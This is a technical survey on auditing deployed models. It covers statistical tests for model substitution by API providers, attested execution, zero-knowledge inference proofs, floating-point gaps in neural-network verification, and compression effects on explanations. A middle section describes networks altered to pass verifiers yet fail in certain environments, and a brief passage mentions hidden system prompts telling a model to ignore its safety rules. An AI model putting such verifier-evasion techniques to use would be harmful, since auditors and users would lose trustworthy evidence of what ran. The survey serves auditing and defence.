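| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Request | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics chip | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
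| Time to check on one processor core | about 21 seconds | about 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The overhead ratios are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a standard serving program and Sable's is Solberg's own. The progress is still large. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

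These figures allow a rough estimate of how long ExpProof's method would take on a language model. A LIME explanation with 300 samples needs 301 runs of the model. At FlashProve's speed, with 1,024 tokens in each prompt, proving those runs would take about 47 minutes on one chip, not counting the time to prove the fit itself. That would be practical for a disputed medical or credit decision, but not for every reply in a chat service.

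The proofs also cover less than their names suggest. Solberg points out that under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only the single most likely token after a given text. Both systems also replace the developer's released model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose results do not vary with the hardware, and the proofs apply only to that version. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version and the original differed on the most likely next token 13.7 per cent of the time, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 83.2 per cent for the original to 81.8 per cent for Sable's version. Solberg puts the corresponding rate of disagreement for FlashProve at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent on two sets of text. An inspector relying on such proofs should therefore examine the whole-number version, and the provider has to use that version for its customers.

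The proof software needs assurance of its own. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match, so a person still has to compare them.

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still requiring research and development, and none of the four vendors it studied offered them. FlashProve has since weakened the argument that these proofs require too much computation at this scale, though Anthropic describes it as "intermediate progress". According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, it is technically feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Hardware attestation can provide similar evidence with much less computation, if the customer trusts the chip's maker.

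## Checking which language model a commercial service runs

A company that builds a product on a language model usually rents the model. It sends text to an endpoint, an internet address that a provider operates for one named model, and pays by the token. Nothing in the reply proves which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what the customer might get instead: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised (compressed) copy, a version with extra training, or another developer's model. Smaller and compressed models are cheaper to run, so a provider can profit from the switch. It may also redirect requests because the requested model's servers are busy.

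Replies can also change by accident while the model's name stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, the assistant Grok ran three times on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider places before the user's text.

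If the model's weights are public, a customer can run her own copy and compare its replies with the service's.

### Two statistical tests

A customer can't verify the model by checking that its replies are identical to those from a known copy. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. But when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at this setting to several services and to their own copies of two models, the replies never matched exactly. They attributed this to differences in software and to small variations in how graphics chips calculate.

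In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing, which compares the distributions of replies instead. Cai and colleagues apply this test.

1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, which are random strings from Wikipedia in several languages, and fixes the temperature at 1 and the length at 50 tokens.
2. She collects replies from the service and from her reference copy.
3. She computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart the two sets are.
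4. She mixes the two sets, splits them at random into two new ones and computes the discrepancy again. She does this 1,000 times.
5. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the original, she concludes that the service differs from the reference.

To compute the discrepancy, let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which replies x and y have the same token. If P is the distribution of the reference's replies and Q that of the service's, then

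MMD² = (average k for two replies from P) + (average k for two replies from Q) − 2 × (average k for one reply from each)

For example, suppose every reply is a single word. The reference returns "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent of the time, while the service returns each word half the time. Two reference replies agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, two service replies agree with probability 0.5, and a reference reply and a service reply agree with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. MMD² is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if P and Q were equal.

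In a small sample, a discrepancy of 0.08 could arise by chance. The random splits show how large the discrepancy gets when the labels "service" and "reference" are assigned at random. The 5 per cent cutoff sets the false-alarm rate, so a service identical to the reference would fail about one test in twenty.

For longer replies, this discrepancy adds up the squared differences in token frequencies at each position. It does not measure how tokens combine, so two services that used the same tokens equally often at every position, but in different combinations, would pass.

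The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 replies to the same prompt with her own copy of the reference model. To score each of these replies and the service's reply, she finds each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of the ranks. She then finds the percentile of the service's score among her 100. If the service runs the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so over 100 prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. She checks this with a standard test of uniformity, again with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

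### What the tests detect and miss

Both tests usually detect a wholly different model, but a compressed copy is much harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a compressed copy, from none to all, and averaged the chance of detection over that range. A test that couldn't distinguish the copy from the original would score about 0.05 if its false-alarm rate were 5 per cent.

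| Model | 4-bit copy: ranks | 4-bit copy: MMD | 8-bit copy: ranks | 8-bit copy: MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

So an auditor who sends 100 requests has little chance of detecting an 8-bit copy. Cai and colleagues found the MMD test similarly weak. On smaller models, its chance of detecting an 8-bit copy stayed below 0.2, even when the copy produced every reply. The test did better on larger models, but not when the 8-bit copy produced only a fifth of the replies.

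Simpler checks also fail to detect compression. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that they did no better than chance at telling a model from its 8-bit copy. When models were prompted to identify themselves, their answers included their family and developer but almost never their size or precision. Compression barely changed scores on standard tests. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 per cent.

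Hidden changes to instructions are easier to find. When Zhu and colleagues added system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the same scale. It also detected extra training after a single pass through 500 examples, and it was more sensitive than the MMD test to changes in temperature.

That sensitivity causes false alarms over harmless changes. In one audit of a live Mistral endpoint, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced the alarm rate to 21 per cent. Moving a model to a different type of graphics chip raised the MMD test's alarm rate to 8 to 14 per cent, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for the rank test.

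Honest providers also choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much this variation weakens an auditor's tests. The company generated replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations per experiment and set each test's threshold high enough that no configuration would trigger an alarm more than 5 per cent of the time. At those thresholds, neither the rank test nor the MMD test ever detected a service that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with a related model.

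The company's own test starts from how surprising each reply is to the claimed model. For a reply of L tokens, let s_t be the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t the surprise the model expects there, and σ_t² its variance. The score is

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

The auditor recalculates the scores at many temperatures and keeps the temperature at which the batch's average score is closest to zero. This corrects for settings that shift the scores of all replies together. A reply from another model tends to stay surprising at any temperature, so she counts the replies with z above 3 and compares the count with the threshold.

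On 26 endpoints running the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, the test detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. But in one experiment it never detected the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider charges.

The test deliberately accepts a default system prompt, repetition penalties and variants in numerical precision as legitimate configurations. That makes sense in a dispute over billing, but a customer who relies on an explanation may care about these differences, since a system prompt can change a decision. A statistical test can't determine which differences matter, so the contract would have to specify the configuration as well as the model's name.

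### Measurements of live services

According to *AgentProv* (2026), Gao's team found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints gave replies whose distribution differed from the reference. That figure does not separate model substitution from innocent differences in settings and software.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, a riskier part of the market. These services offer models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell them. The researchers traced 17 such services through the code of 187 academic papers, then tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and compares the replies with a database of known models to find the closest match.

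Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Other mismatches are harder to explain as fraud. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, which would not save a reseller money. On test endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases, so error alone is unlikely to account for eleven mismatches. LLMmap missed 5 per cent of substitutions, and model equality testing missed 18.7 per cent.

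All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini-2.5-flash matched the model's fingerprint, two of them closely. But on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing exam questions, they averaged 37 per cent, against 83.8 per cent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. These resellers are not typical of the market, but the result shows that an endpoint can match a model's fingerprint and still perform far worse on a particular task, so a hospital that checked only the fingerprint could miss the problem.

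Differences also turn up among providers that sell access openly. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked endpoints for random numbers and strings, because each model's answers depart from randomness in a characteristic way. They compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found a difference in 14, which they attribute to quantisation and low-level software. Other methods fingerprint a model by the limits of its knowledge (*KBF*, 2026) or by the software tools it calls (*AgentProv*).

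Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, but they can compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the service reports for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method tests whether their averages have shifted. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of extra training. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

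The team followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software. It also works only on endpoints that report probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so.

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues extended the monitoring to endpoints that return only text. Near temperature zero, a model gives the same first token every time, so a small change to the weights usually doesn't alter the reply. But when a prompt leaves two tokens almost tied, a tiny change can break the tie. The team finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. Monitoring them costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

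### Attested execution

Cai and colleagues conclude that no test of outputs is reliable against a determined provider. They recommend attested execution, in which the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. In their design, the evidence builds up in stages.

The main processor starts a protected virtual machine and measures its software by hashing the operating system's core, the start-up files and the start-up command. The start-up files include a program that checks the rest of the disk, so the measurement indirectly covers the software that runs the model. That software hashes the weights. A graphics chip with its own protection connects through an encrypted channel.

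The processor puts the measurement into a report and signs it. The customer's software can then make four comparisons:

- the signature with the chipmaker's certificate;
- the measurement with the value that the published, open-source software should produce;
- the hash of the weights with the hash of the public model;
- the key that secures her connection with the one created inside the protected machine, so that she knows the replies come from there.

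A secret model has no public hash, but the customer can still see whether the hash changes from day to day.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost in speed for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

| | Protected | Unprotected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token, one request | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Wait for first token, 64 requests at once | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 99 | 117 | 15% |
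| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 943 | 971 | 3% |

A busy provider would care most about the last row. The 3 per cent slowdown supports Schnabl and colleagues' expectation that attestation would have much less overhead on protected graphics chips than in their prototype, but the measurement covers only a small model on a single chip.

The customer must still trust the chipmaker, and researchers have found flaws in this kind of hardware. Someone also has to check that the open-source software does what it should and publish the correct hashes. Customers can't use this method unless the provider offers attestation.

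A hash of the weights also covers only part of the system. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, points out that a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, through a system prompt, retrieved documents, or adjustments to the model's internal activity or token scores. He proves that adjusting the scores alone can produce almost any behaviour. If the model gives token w the probability P(w) and the provider wants Q(w), adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each token's score achieves this exactly, as long as Q gives nonzero probability only to tokens that the model could already produce.

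For example, suppose a loan assistant's weights give "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. An added layer that subtracts 0.405 from the score for "approve" and adds 0.405 to the score for "refuse" reverses the probabilities. An outsider would see the same replies from a model whose weights favoured refusal, so she can't tell whether the weights or the added layer caused the refusals, however many replies she collects.

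Camargo proposes that the signed report include the time and hashes of the steering rules, sampling settings and serving code, as well as the weights. He adds that such a report would prove which rules ran, but not that they were fair. He does not present evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial ends.

### Explaining and replaying a decision

A service that rents out an open model does not expose the model's internals, so anyone who wants to explain the model by its internal mechanism has to study a copy. In the loan example, a perfectly faithful explanation of the copy would describe a model that leans towards approval, while the service leans towards refusal.

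Passing a statistical test makes some errors of this kind less likely. If 200 requests turn up nothing unusual, the provider has probably not replaced the model with one from another family. The result is much weaker evidence against an 8-bit copy, and *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* found that explanations failed their check under compression, among other changes. The test also assesses a batch of replies, whereas an applicant wants an explanation of one decision. If a tenth of requests go to another model, she can't learn from the batch result which model refused her, but she could from a signed record attached to each reply.

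Even an openly announced update can cause difficulty, because a bank may have to justify a refusal months later, after the provider has replaced the model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls the resulting shortfall the verifiability gap. It equals the verification that a decision requires minus what the retained evidence can support, or zero if the evidence is sufficient.

Han gave 32 invented financial cases, covering credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management, to four dated releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. Each release judged every case three times under the same instructions. The second release reached the same usual verdict as the first in every case, but the third and fourth each matched the first in only 29 cases (90.6 per cent). All the changed verdicts were more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases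 differed from the first on different cases, so a bank could not have used the overall rate to predict which of its old decisions would change.

The provider had also withdrawn a control that helps with replay, so requests to the newest model that set the temperature to zero returned an error. Even without that control, the newest model departed from its usual verdict in only one of 960 runs, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for the three changed cases. The experiment is small, though, and it compares versions with different names, so it provides no evidence that Anthropic secretly replaced a model.

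An ordinary credit model can cause the same problem. Han trained a logistic regression on 5,808 records of home-equity credit applications, then retrained it on 7,745, keeping the code and decision thresholds the same. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall, but their decisions differed on 23 of 1,937 new applications. The old version gave applicant 2270 a risk score of 0.5580 and refused her, because the threshold for refusal was 0.55. The new version gave her 0.5488 and referred her to a human reviewer. All 23 applications had scores close to a threshold. Similarly, the prompts most sensitive to a change in a language model are those where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next.

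An explanation computed on the new model could be entirely faithful to that model and still fail to explain why applicant 2270 was refused, because the new model would not have refused her. Han could test the stated reasons on the old model by changing three factors one at a time. Each change turned the refusal into a referral, as the reasons implied.

A signed attestation could prove which version was used to refuse the applicant, but the bank would still need access to that version to run it again. Han recommends that institutions keep the model, along with the inputs, settings, thresholds and responses from other software used in each decision. If a provider won't release the model, he advises running a different one locally or giving the rented system less authority.

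## Neural networks that pass verification and behave differently in deployment

Keeping an old model lets a bank rerun a disputed decision, but the rerun can give a different output on a different computer, because hardware and software determine how numbers are rounded and in what order they are added. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can be large. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its accuracy was 98.11 per cent in one environment and 0.11 per cent in another. Programs meant to prove networks safe still certified it, and because the weights were the same in both environments, a hash or signature on them would have been valid in both.

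### What a verifier proves

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network assign the image to a different class. A robustness verifier takes an input x* and a distance ε, and tries to prove that the network gives every input within ε of x* the same class as x*. It can return "true", "false" or, if it can't settle a difficult case, "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

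A proof of this kind covers every input in the region, which testing cannot do. However, it applies to what Szász and colleagues call the theoretical network, f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights and all arithmetic is exact. The device runs the deployed network, r(x; θ, env), where env stands for everything in the environment that affects the calculation, including the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. If the order varies from run to run, r(x; θ, env) is the set of all outputs that could occur.

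A verifier is theoretically sound if its "true" verdicts hold for f. It is practically sound if they hold for every output that r can produce in the given environment. In parallel work cited by Szász and colleagues, Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between f and r the implementation gap. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't close this gap, because the verifier still analyzes f.

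### Why the same sum can have two answers

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating point, as a limited number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 significant binary digits and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53. In single precision, the next number after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so if a program adds 1 to 2^24, the computer rounds the result back to 2^24.

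| Calculation, from left to right | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows contain the same three terms, so in single precision the answer depends on the order in which they are added. Each neuron in a network adds up many products. To save time, a graphics chip splits this sum into parts and calculates them at the same time. How it splits the sum can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the chip processes together.

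Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function some networks apply to each neuron's output. It divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic a larger x always gives a larger result. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller result, 0.93749994.

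### When bounds cover the deployed result

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic. They carry a lower and an upper bound through the calculation instead of a single number. At each step they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between the final bounds.

Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds from interval arithmetic also contain the deployed result if the verifier uses the device's number format and adds in the same order as the device. So interval arithmetic is practically sound when the order is fixed and known and the verifier follows it.

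They also prove that this guarantee fails if the order is unknown or random. Suppose a verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2^24 in single precision. Every step is exact, so both bounds equal 16,777,218. A device that starts with 2^24 rounds away each 1 in turn and gets 16,777,216, which lies outside the bounds. More elaborate verifiers, which track formulas instead of intervals, have the same weakness for a simple sum like this one.

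To be safe when numbers are added in a random order, a verifier could find the orders that give the smallest and largest results and compute its bounds from those. No simple rule finds these orders. For example, adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them in general is NP-hard, which would make an efficient method that always works very unlikely.

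### The altered digit recogniser

Szász and colleagues started with a published network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's developers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Szász's team made five altered versions that behave normally in some environments and misclassify almost everything in others. The behavior depends on the precision of the arithmetic in two versions and on the order of operations in the other three.

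The researchers ran the order-sensitive versions in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then gave altered networks to eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, using the first 100 test images.

| Altered network | Environments with 98.11% accuracy | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Verifier configurations that missed the change |
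|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (two versions) | one precision | the other precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 8 of 8 | none | 10 of 10 |

In PyTorch on the graphics chip, Order 1 was 98.11 per cent accurate on batches of ten images and 0.11 per cent accurate on single images. An auditor who tested it in batches of ten to save time would have found nothing wrong, but a customer who submitted a single image on the same machine would almost always have got a wrong answer.

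The verifiers should have certified none of the 100 images for the altered networks. The complete verifiers had certified 97 for the original network, and most of those that failed on the altered networks certified 97 again. Four configurations gave the right answer for Order 2, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because either the bounds were wide enough or the verifier added in a different order.

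The result for Order 3 is weaker evidence than the others because that network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a practically sound verifier has to cover them all. Their case doesn't depend on Order 3, because every configuration also failed on a precision-sensitive network. That failure can arise from a common mismatch in precision. Nine of the ten configurations calculated in double precision, whereas the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries usually default to single precision.

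An attacker would need control of the weights and some knowledge of the target environment. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are "quite obvious to detect" for someone who looks at the weights, although they think a determined attacker could hide them better. An inspector who studied the network's internal mechanism might therefore have found the alterations that the proofs did not reveal.

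### Ordinary numerical drift

Rounding can also invalidate a proof about a network that nobody has altered. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took networks trained on digits and small photographs and changed an image's brightness until a verifier could only just certify it. They then searched for nearby images that the running network classified differently, and found some even though the verifier had ruled them out. PyTorch offered five ways to calculate the same type of layer, each with different rounding errors, so they had to search separately for each one.

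Because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify, their result doesn't show how often ordinary decisions are at risk. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence. Murray examined a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and whose code has a machine-checked proof. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. Researchers usually certify these networks at distances of 0.141 to 0.3, where his search found no false certificate for any test image.

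When Murray assumed an adversary who could change the weights, the same search refuted 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates for the three altered networks, each of which had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The share of invalid certificates could be higher, because the search can miss cases. Ordinary rounding is therefore a minor threat to such proofs, but a certifier that ignores rounding can't distinguish a normal network from one altered to exploit rounding.

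Outputs on small devices also vary in ways that rarely change a decision. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers that had three types of processor core between them. With the same software backend, all four gave identical outputs. Changing only the backend on one computer changed the output for every one of 1,000 images, but no predicted label changed. They also describe an earlier study by Schlögl and colleagues, in which one network run with the same copy of the software produced up to 26 different sets of outputs across 75 computers with x86 processors (the type in most PCs).

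*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) states that, for medical images, such differences are harmless while the leading class has a clear margin over the next, and become visible when they change which class leads. The cases at risk are therefore near ties, as with the loan applicants whose scores were close to a threshold.

Language models encounter near ties more often, because they choose a token at every step and each choice affects the rest of the reply. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), three systems ran the same model on a question about the 1966 World Cup. The token scores differed across all three, and one system predicted a different token. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites evidence that batch size, precision, and the number and type of graphics chips can materially change replies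 even when the model always picks the most likely token. Results can also vary between runs on a single machine. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), one operation on AMD hardware gave three different results over 10,000 runs with the same input, although it was consistent on Nvidia hardware.

### How compression changes explanations

Compression changes the weights themselves, so it can have a much larger effect than rounding. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) took five common image networks that distinguished pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, and compressed them from 32 bits per weight to 8 and to 4. For each image, they compared the explanations of the original and compressed networks, using LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the decision.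 The table gives the average correlation between the two networks' heatmaps, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly.

| Network | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
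| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

At 8 bits, EfficientNet-B0 still had competitive accuracy, but its LIME explanations had little in common with the original model's. The team also measured the overlap between each original model's heatmap and its quantized version's by marking the most important fifth of the pixels in each heatmap and dividing the number marked in both by the number marked in either. For LIME at 8 bits, this ratio was 0.14 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.80 for DenseNet161.

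Some of the change may come from LIME's random sampling rather than from compression, and sampling may affect some networks more than others. Grad-CAM doesn't sample, and its correlations fell much less, but they still fell to 0.670 for EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, so sampling can't be the whole cause. The experiment covers only two simple tasks. Its clearest result is that the effect depends heavily on the network, so an engineer who found that compression barely affected DenseNet161 could not assume the same of MobileNetV2.

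Compression seems to do less damage to the explanations that language models give in words. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) finds that compression lowered the quality of these explanations by up to 8.5 per cent but left their faithfulness largely unchanged. An explanation of the original model still cannot replace one of the compressed model.

### Ways to close the implementation gap

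Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment, and suggest starting with deterministic environments, where the same input always leads to the same operations in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that such environments are possible even for language models. In its tests, a seven-billion-parameter model ran ten times on each of seven Nvidia graphics chips. Repeated runs on the same type of chip gave identical internal values at all three batch sizes tested. The values also matched across chips with the same generation of arithmetic units, but not across generations.

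Engineers who control the environment also need to record what actually ran. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular software backend for one test, the program used a different one without raising an error. They discovered this from the records of each run and had to discard the comparison. An engineer who had recorded only the requested configuration would have documented the wrong backend.

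Another option is to replace floating point with fixed-point or whole-number arithmetic. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order if no intermediate sum exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for the same reason. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, the 8-bit version of the small classifier gave identical outputs on all four computers and with both backends. Two larger 8-bit networks also gave identical outputs for 500 photographs each on two different processors.

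8-bit weights alone don't guarantee reproducible outputs. Some x86 processors cap intermediate sums at 16 bits, which can make the outputs differ. *The Integer Alibi* investigates differences between implementations of 8-bit language models. Whole-number arithmetic can make the deployed network reproducible, but the conversion may already have changed the explanations, as Rabbi and colleagues found.

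A third approach is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the examples and an incorrect one on 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

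Murray gets better results by adding an allowance for rounding to an existing test. Let m be the margin between the score of the predicted class and that of another class, and let L be the most that this margin can change per unit of distance from the input. In exact arithmetic, the prediction is safe within distance ε if m > Lε for every other class. Murray requires

m > Lε + B

where B is a limit on the combined rounding errors at the input and at any point within ε of it. Suppose m is 0.50, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, so Lε is 0.45. The input passes the exact test with 0.05 to spare. It also passes Murray's test if B is 0.02, but not if B is 0.06.

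The mathematical limit on rounding error holds for any order of addition, which removes the main difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order. His certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found and, at the usual distances, certified nothing on the networks with altered weights. For normal networks, the share of test images certified usually fell only slightly, as on MNIST, where it went from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell much further, from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent, but measurements in double precision before deployment raised it to 32.95 per cent.

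Murray's method is limited to fairly small networks of a simple type. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it doesn't cover chips or combined operations that depart from the standard rounding rules. So it weakens the claim that no verifier can be sound in practice, but it doesn't yet help with the large models and specialised chips that many commercial services use.

### An explanation computed on a workstation

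Suppose an analyst loads the approved weights on a workstation and uses them to explain a decision made by a small device. She has authenticated the file, but her explanation describes r(x; θ, workstation), while the decision came from r(x; θ, device). If both machines use the same weights and precision and nobody has tampered with the network, differences in rounding will usually have little effect on an attribution. If the device runs a compressed version, she needs to explain that version. If she uses LIME, she can collect the outputs from the device itself.

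Counterfactual explanations need more care even without compression, because the changed input lies right next to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny numerical difference can reverse the decision. The workstation might report that an extra $5,000 of income would have led to approval when the deployed model's output would still be a refusal at exactly that figure.

In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), from the certification company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, present an audit catalogue for machine-learning models. It requires guarantees that a model computes the identical function on the deployed system and on the system where its quality was checked. They warn that converting a model to a common exchange format such as ONNX is not enough, because software libraries implement the same functions in subtly different ways. Manino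 and colleagues likewise note that ONNX files lack implementation details a verifier would need. The catalogue so far covers only low-risk applications.

If "identical" means bit for bit, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's classifier would have failed the requirement when they changed the backend, even though every label stayed the same. An auditor could instead require the same decisions, and scores within a stated tolerance, on a set of test inputs, which would be enough for ordinary drift. To have a chance of catching a network like Order 1, she would have to test the deployed system with its real settings, including the batch size, much as aviation's method has developers measure performance on the target hardware. She can check a counterfactual the same way, by submitting the changed input to the device and seeing whether the decision changes.

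## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

Some explanation methods produce nearly the same result whatever the model has learned. An auditor may therefore have good evidence that the right model is running with the right settings and still receive an explanation that has little to do with that model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simple test. The auditor replaces the trained weights with random numbers, runs the explanation method again, and checks whether the explanation changes.

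### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a method rates as important to an image classifier's decision. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

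| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures how the output responds to each pixel | map changed |
| Grad-CAM | uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | almost none |
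| Integrated gradients | adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |

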